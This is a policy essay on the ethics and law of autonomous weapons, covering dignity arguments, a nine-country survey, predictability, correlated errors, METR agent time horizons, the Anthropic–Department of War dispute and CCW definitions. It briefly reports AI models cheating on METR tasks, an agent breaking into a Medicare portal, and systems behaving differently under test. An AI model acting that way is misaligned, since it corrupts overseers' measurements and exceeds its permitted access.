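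If a machine did understand what a life was worth, the objection would lapse only if the machine also acted on that understanding. A machine that understood but didn't care would be open to the same objection as the sociopath, and an army could not easily tell which kind it had bought. The authors do not treat their objection as absolute, since they think a weapon could be good enough at avoiding mistakes to outweigh it.

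### What people owe to those they kill

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in certain restricted settings, but he tries to defend the intuition that something is still wrong with it. He builds on Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must relate to enemies as people, and that what we do to them must be compatible with that relationship. Sparrow thinks the relationship is missing when a weapon chooses the target, because in an important sense nobody has decided that this person should die. He considers that absence itself disrespectful.

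Put like this, the argument is not quite neutral about minds, because saying "nobody has decided" assumes that the machine is not a person. If it were, somebody would have decided. But the argument can be restated so that it concerns only humans. People who set out to kill someone owe that person their own consideration, and they cannot delegate this duty. Similarly, if you owe a friend an apology, you can't fulfill that obligation by hiring someone to apologize for you, however sincere they are.

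The problem with this version is that armies delegate all the time. A general who orders an assault relies on the troops to consider each enemy soldier they meet. If a soldier can show consideration on the general's behalf, a machine that truly understood might be able to do the same. To rule this out, the argument's supporters have to say that the consideration must come from a fellow human being, of whatever rank. The argument is then neutral in the relevant sense, because it doesn't depend on the facts about machine minds. It is still controversial, since anyone who thinks a machine with understanding would be our moral equal could call it a prejudice.

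Heyns later described the same wrong from the victim's side. In a 2017 article that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he wrote that a person under attack by an autonomous weapon has no way, "futile or not," to appeal to the enemy's humanity. That seems true of any weapon now in service, but it would not be true of a machine that could be moved by an appeal. This version of the argument therefore depends again on a premise about what machines lack.

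### Landmines, artillery and hateful soldiers

Jenkins and Purves, who had helped make the argument about right reasons, did not accept Sparrow's argument. In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), they call the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory." A gunner who fires at a map reference twenty kilometres away never sees the people there, let alone considers them individually, and killing someone with a landmine shows that person no respect. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether an autonomous weapon or a human kills a combatant.

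War has also never been respectful. Paul Scharre calls the dignity objection "unusual, almost bizarre," because no tradition gives combatants a right to a dignified death. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in The Strategy Bridge, quotes him and adds that machines do not feel the anger or wish for revenge that lead humans to commit war crimes. A prisoner might reasonably prefer an indifferent guard to one who hates him.

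Supporters of the dignity argument can accept the comparison with landmines. Heyns mentioned the machine's lack of morality as one reason why states had banned them, though the main reason was surely that mines go on killing civilians long after a war ends. Artillery is harder for supporters to explain. Their best reply is probably that a commander decided to fire at that place and time, using some information about who was there, whereas nobody makes such a decision about the target of a weapon that searches for hours. But this is a difference of degree, since the commander of a Harpy battery also chooses an area, only a much larger one. On this view, the argument counts most against weapons that search for people over wide areas for long periods, and not at all against a Phalanx gun.

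The hateful soldier fails in a duty he could have kept, and the failure is his own, whereas an army that sends autonomous weapons to kill people makes the lack of consideration its policy. This difference answers the charge of inconsistency but does not show that the policy is worse for the people caught up in the war. If the weapons killed half as many civilians as soldiers would, the civilians spared would also have some claim to respect.

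Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, reviewed the debate in 2019. She concluded that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too, and that "dignity" has too many meanings to be the only basis for the case against autonomous weapons. She advised opponents to rely on several kinds of objection. That seems right, because many of the replies above depend on matters of degree. Negotiators have since removed ethical language from the UN text.

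### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky, both international lawyers, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could obey IHL as well as human soldiers, or better, which most critics of the weapons dispute. They object instead that a machine would use all the force that the law allows.

IHL permits soldiers to attack certain people but never requires them to attack everyone they lawfully can. A soldier can therefore hold fire for reasons the law does not mention. Shany and Shereshevsky take their main example from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which quotes George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. He could lawfully have shot the man but didn't, partly because he had come to shoot at Fascists, and the trousers made him see the man as a fellow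 creature.

Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on Orwell's freedom to act either way, whether from pity, principle or whim. They also see merit in reading the story as a case for compassion, but they don't rest their argument on it because the standard reply is that feelings also make soldiers cruel. If a weapon makes the decision, the soldiers who sent it lose the freedom to choose, and the person it targets loses any hope that someone will relent. The character of war could also change, because armies now use only part of the force available to them, while weapons that attacked every lawful target they found might use all of it, all the time.

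The paper concedes that a large reduction in suffering could outweigh the objection, so it asks states to prove that a new weapon would achieve this before they use it, ideally when they review its legality. It also concedes that engineers might build weapons that sometimes hold fire as humans do, which would weaken the argument. But it points out that such restraint would itself follow a script, and it finds few signs that any state plans to build it. The paper favors a new treaty requiring human control. If there is none, the human right to life is, in its view, a better basis for the requirement than IHL, which doesn't address the matter.

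The argument is that a weapon's course is fixed in advance, while humans can choose. That describes a Harpy well enough, but it fits an agent built on a language model less well, because even the agent's makers cannot always say what it will do, and it sometimes refuses instructions. An open outcome also cannot be all that matters. If an engineer added a random number generator that spared one target in fifty, the target could hope, but hardly anyone would think that this restored his dignity. The important thing seems to be that a person could have relented. Understood this way, the argument is about a freedom that humans give up when they hand over the decision, whatever the machine is like inside. A machine that could feel pity would give its targets some hope, but the soldiers would still have given up their choice.

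Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend the objection to software that only recommends targets. A commander who follows a recommendation usually trusts the software to know whether the target is lawful, but he can still decide to spare it. They think this holds even if automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is strong, because the commander keeps the formal power to refuse. The law, after all, holds soldiers responsible for what they do under heavy pressure.

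A merely formal power to hold fire is a very low bar for control, and Roff and Moyes would not accept it. An officer who sees only coordinates and a confidence score may be as formally free to hold fire as Orwell was when he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War, but Orwell could see that the man was holding up his trousers as he ran.

### What the public objects to

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a survey of 9,000 adults, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling firm Ipsos questioned them online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not, and each set ran from analysis, through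 recommendations during combat, to systems that act by themselves. These are the mean ratings in four of the countries:

| Use of AI | Lethal? | UK | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find supply routes | No | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.06 | 5.14 |
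| Identifying targets for future air strikes | Yes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 |

People in all nine countries preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the weapon that destroys enemy units by itself lowest. But its rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain.

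Public unease therefore rises with both lethality and autonomy, and it is greatest when a system has both. In Britain, drones that disrupt communications score 0.37 points below satellite analysis, and picking targets for air strikes scores 0.41 below. If the two effects added up, an autonomous lethal weapon would score 0.78 below satellite analysis, but it scores 1.19 below. The other three countries in the table show the same pattern. Some of the extra drop may come from the wording, because only the autonomous weapon item says "without human intervention", and respondents may have imagined someone supervising the drones. That item also describes a defence system, and a weapon sent out to hunt people would probably have scored lower. In most of these countries, between a quarter and a third of respondents gave the item no rating.

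Respondents were much firmer about the principle. When asked whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, they gave a mean agreement rating above 6 out of 7 in all four countries. Many of them must therefore have given a fairly tolerant rating to a weapon that makes such decisions without human control. Roff and Moyes's premise is that the public rejects force without human control. The survey supports this as a description of people's principles, but much less as a description of how they judge a particular weapon.

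Jungherr and colleagues also looked at which attitudes were associated with support for military AI. Opposition in principle to lethal autonomy had almost no association with the combined ratings of the six uses, which fell by only 0.01 points for each extra point of opposition. It was associated with lower ratings of the autonomous lethal weapon, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17. Expecting AI to benefit society had a much stronger association with the combined ratings, which rose by 0.45 points for each extra point, followed by readiness to use military force, at 0.17 points.

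The researchers expected people who saw greater risks in AI, such as a loss of control over our lives or a threat to humanity, to be less favourable to its military use, but these people were slightly more favourable, by 0.10 points. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who think AI is dangerous may not want their own country to go without it while its adversaries arm. The survey was taken at one time, so it cannot test this explanation. Respondents were also not asked why they objected to machines deciding about life and death, so somebody who thinks machines understand nothing could have given the same answers as somebody who thinks humans owe it to each other to make the decision themselves.

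### Detention, dismissal and booking a hotel

The version of the dignity argument that states a human duty also applies outside war. If people owe someone their own consideration before doing something grave to them, that duty should also cover locking someone up, dismissing an employee or taking a child from its parents. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), another paper by Jenkins and Purves, expects humans to hand many morally important decisions to machines, including decisions about who gets benefits and who bears burdens. It notes that ethicists often worry that robots will lack capacities such as empathy. That worry is again a negative claim about minds, but the duty can hold without it.

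Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about choice carries over rather well to AI agents. Employment law may allow a firm to dismiss a worker who has missed a certain number of shifts, but it rarely requires the firm to do so. A manager who knows that the worker's wife is dying can let the matter drop. An agent given the rule and the power to enforce it might dismiss everyone the rule covers. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti draw on administrative law, the law that governs how officials decide, to argue that armies must exercise discretion when they use force. Decisions about detention or benefits already belong to administrative law, so applying the idea to them would mean using it in its original field.

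Civilian decisions differ from killing in two ways that weaken the case for a strict rule. A court can release a detainee and a firm can reinstate a worker, so a prompt review by a human with real authority might be enough, whereas a dead soldier cannot appeal. Discretion is also less reliably kind outside war. When a soldier decides not to use force that the law permits, the effect on the target can only be merciful. When a manager chooses between two applicants for one job, leniency towards one is a loss for the other, and discretion leaves room for favourites and prejudices. Someone who has dealt with a hostile official might prefer the machine. A right to demand a human decision may therefore suit some of these cases better than a ban on automated ones. (Some laws already require a human in certain decisions about persons.)

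The argument does not apply to most of what general agents do. When an agent books a flight or fixes a bug, it makes no grave decision about anyone, so nobody is denied consideration they were owed. Whether the argument applies depends on how a tool is used. An agent that writes a program to rank job applicants has not rejected any of them, but an employer who lets the program reject people without anyone reviewing their applications has handed a decision about people to a machine.

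The argument also doesn't single out the most dangerous agents. An agent that mistakenly shut down a city's power supply could kill more people than a Harpy without deciding anything about any of them. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal made no decision about any patient. Any case for restricting agents like these in advance has to rest on the harm they might do and how well the people who run them can foresee it.

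## How far does unpredictability justify a limit, and when does it lapse?

Anyone who deploys a machine should have a fair idea of what it will do. In war this is a legal duty, and the ICRC bases much of its case for limiting autonomous weapons on it. But that case may not last, because engineers might one day build weapons whose effects are easier to predict than the behaviour of frightened soldiers.

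### Checking every strike in advance

IHL obliges the people who plan or launch an attack to make sure that it is lawful. The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that, to do this, they must be able to "anticipate, control and limit" the effects of their weapons. An officer who fires a missile at a bridge can check the bridge first, but one who activates an autonomous weapon has no particular target to check, and nobody will intervene later. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. Similarly, several treaty duties on mines apply from the moment soldiers lay them.

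The officer must judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and must allow for foreseeable changes before it strikes. Nobody can do this for an endless list of outcomes, so the officer has to limit the targets, the area and the time. Even these limits don't help if nobody can understand or predict how the weapon will respond to what it senses. Using such a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing", and IHL already prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective.

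The type of target makes a large difference. A warship remains a military objective from one day to the next. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon activated while soldiers are using the bus might strike after the civilians have returned. People change status even faster, because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at once. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

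The draft UN report of July 2026 contained neither rule, although earlier versions had limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. It did prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and it required the weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC urged states to keep both provisions.

### The weapon and its surroundings

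A landmine is a very predictable machine. The soldier who buries it knows it will explode when something heavy enough presses on it, but doesn't know who will come along the path. Conversely, engineers who test an experimental drone on an empty range may know the position of every dummy target but be unable to say which one the drone will choose.

The user can reduce uncertainty about the surroundings by fencing off the area, shortening the mission or keeping watch, but uncertainty about the weapon itself requires tests or a simpler design. War makes both kinds of uncertainty worse, because an enemy can alter the surroundings with decoys and interfere with the weapon by hacking it or feeding it false signals.

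Machine learning also makes weapons harder to predict and their surroundings harder to check. Engineers who train a system to recognise tanks show it many labelled images and adjust it until its answers are mostly right. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and reading the program doesn't reveal it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* reports that critics call such weapons "unpredictable by design", and notes that some can go on learning while in use. The crew of a Phalanx gun know that it responds to speed and heading, so they know what to look out for. A learned rule might respond to snow, shadows or a new coat of paint, and its users may not find out which until something goes wrong.

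Swarms, in which many machines react to one another, are even harder to predict. The ICRC observes that users could predict what a complex swarm will do only in terms of probabilities, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the swarm's effects on that basis. It concludes that swarm weapons based on machine learning would probably be unlawful by nature.

But gunners rely on probabilities too. Shells scatter around the aiming point, and nobody thinks this makes all artillery unlawful. The difference is that armies have measured the scatter over many firings, and it centres on a place that somebody chose. The objection to the swarm must therefore be that nobody has good grounds for the probabilities, and testing might eventually supply those grounds.

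The objection to unpredictable weapons does not depend on whether machines have minds. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to run under enemy tanks with explosives on their backs. According to the usual account, the trainers had used Soviet tanks, and in battle some of the dogs ran towards those instead. Dogs have minds, and these ones presumably wanted food, but the objection to releasing them also applies to a drone that learned to recognise tanks from the wrong pictures, because either could attack the wrong target.

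### Could machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued for many years that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot doesn't get angry or frightened, and it has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while a target is uncertain. It might also avoid the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations. Arkin's example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing, but some of the crew believed it was descending to attack.

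Arkin claims only that machines might do better than people, who sometimes do very badly. He doesn't claim that they are good enough yet, and he has supported a moratorium until they are. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman add that a permanent ban would deny civilians the benefit if the machines turned out to be safer.

This is a serious argument, and anyone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes has to accept its conclusion if the forecast comes true. The argument has two weaknesses. The forecast is hard to test, because armies seldom know how often their soldiers make the same kind of mistake in comparable conditions. And a robot without anger still carries out the plans of the people who send it, so if a government wants to kill civilians, a machine that never hesitates will make this easier.

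The ICRC's partial reply is that legal obligations fall on people. Machines can carry out technical tasks, but however capable they become, a human must decide whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack.

This holds at any error rate, but it does not by itself justify the proposed ban on targeting people. An officer who studies sound test results and concludes that a weapon is good enough for a certain attack has made the judgement the ICRC asks for. The ban needs the further premise that no target profile can keep up with the ways in which people move, surrender and get hurt. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations. That is a judgement about what technology can do. It may hold for decades, but the objection lapses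 if the technology becomes good enough.

### A thousand engagements

Arkin's comparison concerns how many mistakes a weapon makes on average, and the average can hide most of the danger. In an example with invented numbers, two armies each carry out 1,000 engagements. In the first, each engagement has an independent 1% chance of going wrong. In the second, all the weapons run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that conditions will trigger a fault that spoils all 1,000 engagements. Otherwise, nothing goes wrong.

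| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 100 |
| Chance of no errors at all | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of more than 100 errors | practically zero | 1% |

The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from the average. The first army will nearly always make between 4 and 16 errors and can plan for them, while the second will almost certainly make none but will occasionally have a catastrophe.

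The second army's weapons also look better in the records. If each army fought fifty such campaigns, the first would make about 500 errors, while the second would have a 60% chance of making none in all 50,000 engagements. Anyone who compared the two records would probably buy the second army's weapons, even though they are more dangerous.

Real errors usually fall in between. If each of n engagements has error probability p, and the errors in any two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation in the example is about 32, ten times the figure for independent errors.

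Identical copies of a program will tend to misread the same scene in the same way, so an enemy who discovers a pattern that fools one copy can use it against all of them. Human soldiers also make correlated mistakes, because they share training, orders and rumours, but they differ in eyesight, temperament and experience, and one of them may notice that something is wrong. If the copies make a thousand mistaken strikes in an afternoon, they may do more than a thousand times the damage of one strike, since they could overwhelm hospitals or start a wider war.

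One advantage of copies is that engineers can repair them all at once. This helps only if somebody notices the fault before it has affected most of them, which is a reason to introduce a system gradually and to limit how many copies can act before anyone has looked at the results. The ICRC already proposes limits on the scale of an autonomous weapon's operation, and the example supports such limits even for a weapon that performs extremely well on average.

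General agents fit the example fairly well, because thousands of firms may run copies of one model. If a popular accounting program changed its invoice layout and the model then read the tax line as the total, every firm's agent could start paying the wrong amount on the same morning. A second copy of the model may well misread the invoice too, so a person or a different program would be a better check on the payments.

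Some evidence suggests that a single model's failures do cluster. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, runs an agent several times on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, hardly any tasks would have produced six successes or six failures in a row.

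### How far reliability lags behind capability

METR also publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts an agent will complete with a given probability. The 50% horizon shows roughly what an agent can sometimes do. The 80% horizon is a little closer to what a user can rely on, although the agent still fails one time in five.

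*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, records METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring the higher success rate therefore cuts the task length by more than four fifths. The values depend on the tasks used, and METR's estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% when it changed its task collection in January 2026.

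GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but how much longer has been hard to measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. A month later, METR couldn't settle on a value for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

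METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

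It isn't clear whether reliability is catching up. METR calls the trends for the two horizons very similar, which would keep the ratio between them roughly constant. Commenters in *METR Time Horizons*, a forum discussion, saw the 50% horizon growing faster and wondered whether this was measurement noise. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. If that is right, a firm that splits half-hour jobs into ten-minute ones may gain very little reliability on each piece.

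METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions, and a program can score them, while ordinary work is messier. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. An agent can also fail a task without causing harm, for example by giving up.

Companies have begun to publish figures from real work, and these are lower. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for systems that serve models to users. Some of the improvement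 may come from changes in which tasks staff give to agents, rather than from better models. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the length of real-work task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research institute, expects of its employees.

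An agent that succeeds four times in five is useful for drafting a report that someone will read, but that success rate would be unacceptable for choosing what to bomb.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department quarrelled publicly over reliability. They had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department then insisted on being able to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

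Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in his February *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He rejected mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. Fully autonomous weapons, by contrast, "may prove critical for our national defense," he wrote, but today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable, but that the Department had not accepted.

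Amodei's second reason was that the weapons would need oversight and guardrails that do not exist today. Without proper oversight, he wrote, nobody could rely on them to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. This can be read equally well as a claim about performance or as a denial that machines have some inner capacity. In a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, the company gave only reliability as its reason for excluding the weapons.

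So Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons depended almost entirely on circumstances that could change. The company supported partly autonomous weapons, already supplied Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and offered to help remove the obstacle it complained of. It did not share most of the reasons held by campaigners who welcomed its refusal.

The Department also complained that the model was unreliable. Anthropic worried that it might strike the wrong people, while the Department worried that it might not work when soldiers needed it, and neither worry depends on whether Claude wants anything. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the litigation, reports that officials feared a loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. They pointed out that Claude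 had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use.

In March the Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Department to keep the company's products out of its contracts. Anthropic challenged both decisions, and in August a federal court in California ruled against one of them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), that court also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this second decision covers a wider range of risks than the other and,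 in the majority's view, requires no hostile intent. The majority also found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

The second exclusion remains in force. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them not to (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

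The courts have been deciding whether the government may exclude a supplier, and they can do that without deciding how reliable a weapon should be. If another company accepts the Department's terms and its model is no more reliable than Anthropic's, Anthropic's refusal will not have kept an unreliable model out of a weapon.

### What would it take to lift a limit?

A limit justified by a system's unreliability needs a stated test for when it ends, or its supporters can keep asking for more evidence forever. A statistical rule of thumb can supply part of that test. If a system makes no errors in N independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/N. Showing with that confidence that a weapon errs less than once in 1,000 engagements therefore takes around 3,000 trials without an error.

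The word "independent" is important here. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, those 3,000 trials provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Running more copies of the same model through the same scenarios adds almost nothing, and testers would do better to vary the weather, the terrain, the enemy's tricks and, for an office agent, the software and documents that it meets. (They must also assume that the system behaves during tests as it does in use, which some systems do not.)

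How much evidence to ask for depends on how much harm an error could do. There is no equivalent of international humanitarian law for an agent that reschedules meetings, and its user can tolerate frequent mistakes because they are easy to undo. An agent that controls the valves in a chemical plant should have to meet a standard closer to the military one. The same model might meet the first standard this year and the second only much later, so it would make little sense to set a single date on which AI counts as reliable enough.

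Limiting the damage a machine can do can also satisfy the argument from unpredictability, even if the machine becomes no more predictable. Navies made their automatic guns acceptable largely by pointing them at missiles over open water, where there was little else to hit. A firm can similarly let its agent work on a copy of a database, then compare the copy with the original before replacing the original. The agent's mistakes stay in the copy until someone has had a chance to find them.

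## How have states defined autonomous weapons, and which arguments survived the negotiations?

For years, governments could not agree on which weapons a limit on autonomous weapons should cover. Some defined an autonomous weapon by what it understands, others by what it does. In September 2026, the parties to the CCW accepted a common description that mentions only what a weapon can do. That same week, they cut several of the reasons for limiting such weapons from their text, and in November they postponed deciding whether any limits would be binding.

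### Weapons that understand

Britain's 2011 doctrine note defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction." Such a system would take in its surroundings and choose a course of action that achieved what its commander wanted. The note added that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware." It called a machine "automated" if it followed rules, however complicated, without a human level of understanding.

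Hardly any existing weapon could meet this standard. Royal Navy ships carried the Phalanx gun, but it counted as automated under the British definition because it cannot understand what its captain intends. The Ministry of Defence could therefore say that it had no autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any, without giving up any of its weapons.

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called Britain's definition of autonomous weapons "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought the definition made Britain less useful in the international talks, and asked the government to adopt wording closer to theirs within eight months. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change it. In 2023 a second Lords committee found that the government had no working definition of autonomous weapons.

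The British definition would have caused problems even if more machines had met it, because it depends on whether a machine understands its orders. Suppose an officer tells a drone that runs on a language model to keep the enemy off a bridge until morning, and the drone works out a sensible plan. Two people who agree about everything the drone did could still disagree about whether it is autonomous or merely automated, because one thinks the model understood the order and the other thinks it only imitated understanding. A government could pick whichever answer suited it. A much cruder drone that bombed anything warm would escape every rule that used this definition, because it wouldn't understand its orders at all.

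### Narrow definitions that leave minds out

China gave a similarly narrow definition in a 2018 working paper, with little mention of understanding. It listed five characteristics. The weapon carries a lethal payload, and no human takes part or has control at any stage of its task. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets. It also learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

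A weapon with an off switch would fall outside this description. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target is already unlawful, because international humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks. China said that year that it favoured a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them. A ban in these terms would have restricted China very little. It later used much the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which implies that others could be acceptable.

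Russian working papers instead described a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned device, "other than ordnance," intended to carry out missions without any involvement of an operator. This definition arguably excludes loitering munitions as ordnance, and it could exclude almost every other weapon because an operator is involved at some point, if only to launch it. The word "intended" also makes classification depend a good deal on how someone describes the weapon's purpose.

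A definition of autonomous weapons can cover almost nothing even if it doesn't mention mental states. The British definition covered almost no weapons because it required a mental state that none had. China's had only conditions that an inspector could at least try to check, but it combined so many that almost no weapon met them all.

### Selecting and attacking

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It based this definition on the use of force, and calls selecting and attacking a target the "critical functions" because they matter most when a weapon hurts someone.

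The US directive on autonomous weapons uses nearly the same test. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition. A Phalanx selects a target in this sense when it fires at one of the objects on its radar. Anyone watching can see which object it fires at, so "select" need not refer to a mental act.

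The original Harpy, which its crew cannot call back after launch, shows how far apart these definitions are:

| Definition | What the system must do or be | Is the Harpy covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2011 | Understand higher-level intent and choose how to act on it | No |
| China, 2018 | Be lethal, unsupervised, unstoppable and indiscriminate, and learn beyond expectations | No |
| Russian working papers | Carry out missions with no operator involved, and not be ordnance | Probably not |
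| ICRC and United States | Select and attack targets without human intervention | Yes |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Identify, select and engage a target without human intervention | Yes |

A single word can greatly change the scope of a functional definition. A bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Read literally, the "or" includes a weapon system that only identifies targets and leaves the decision and the firing to a person. Changing "or" to "and" would exclude that system.

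### How paragraph 25 took shape

In September 2025, the draft definition from the UN's expert group covered systems that "can select and engage a target." Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners who follow the talks, called the proposal to add "identify" one of the most debated issues of the week. The addition makes the definition narrower because a weapon must then perform all three functions, so it no longer counts if a person identifies the target. It may also exclude simple mines, which react to pressure without identifying what is pressing on them.

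The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator." A weapon fits this description even if a human sets the parameters of its targets or uses it in a way that kills nobody. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had this wording in his draft by December. His June 2026 version, quoted in Sari (2026), rearranged the sentence but kept all three verbs.

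By the time the group met for its last session on 31 August, this description was paragraph 25 of a draft report. Nigeria praised it as "clear, functional, and technologically neutral." The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the session, shows delegates disagreeing about other things, but nobody in the recorded part of the debate asked for a reference to what a machine understands.

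One question was how to treat "fire-and-forget" weapons. If a pilot chooses a tank and a missile then homes in on it by itself, most people wouldn't say that the missile selected the tank. The draft therefore made an exception for weapons that attack a specific target or group of targets which humans have determined. Bangladesh wanted the text to say "a group of specific targets," because a "specific group of targets" could mean a broad category from which the machine picks individuals. Brazil and Ireland worried that an officer's knowledge of a target gets less reliable the longer the weapon is in the air, so a choice that was specific at launch may no longer mean much an hour later.

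States also disagreed about the word "lethal." South Korea proposed mentioning lethal force in the main sentence. Panama objected that the word has no legal basis in IHL, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property. New Zealand feared the change would make the definition too narrow. It said "lethal" would at least have to refer to what the weapon is capable of, since a particular use might only damage a truck.

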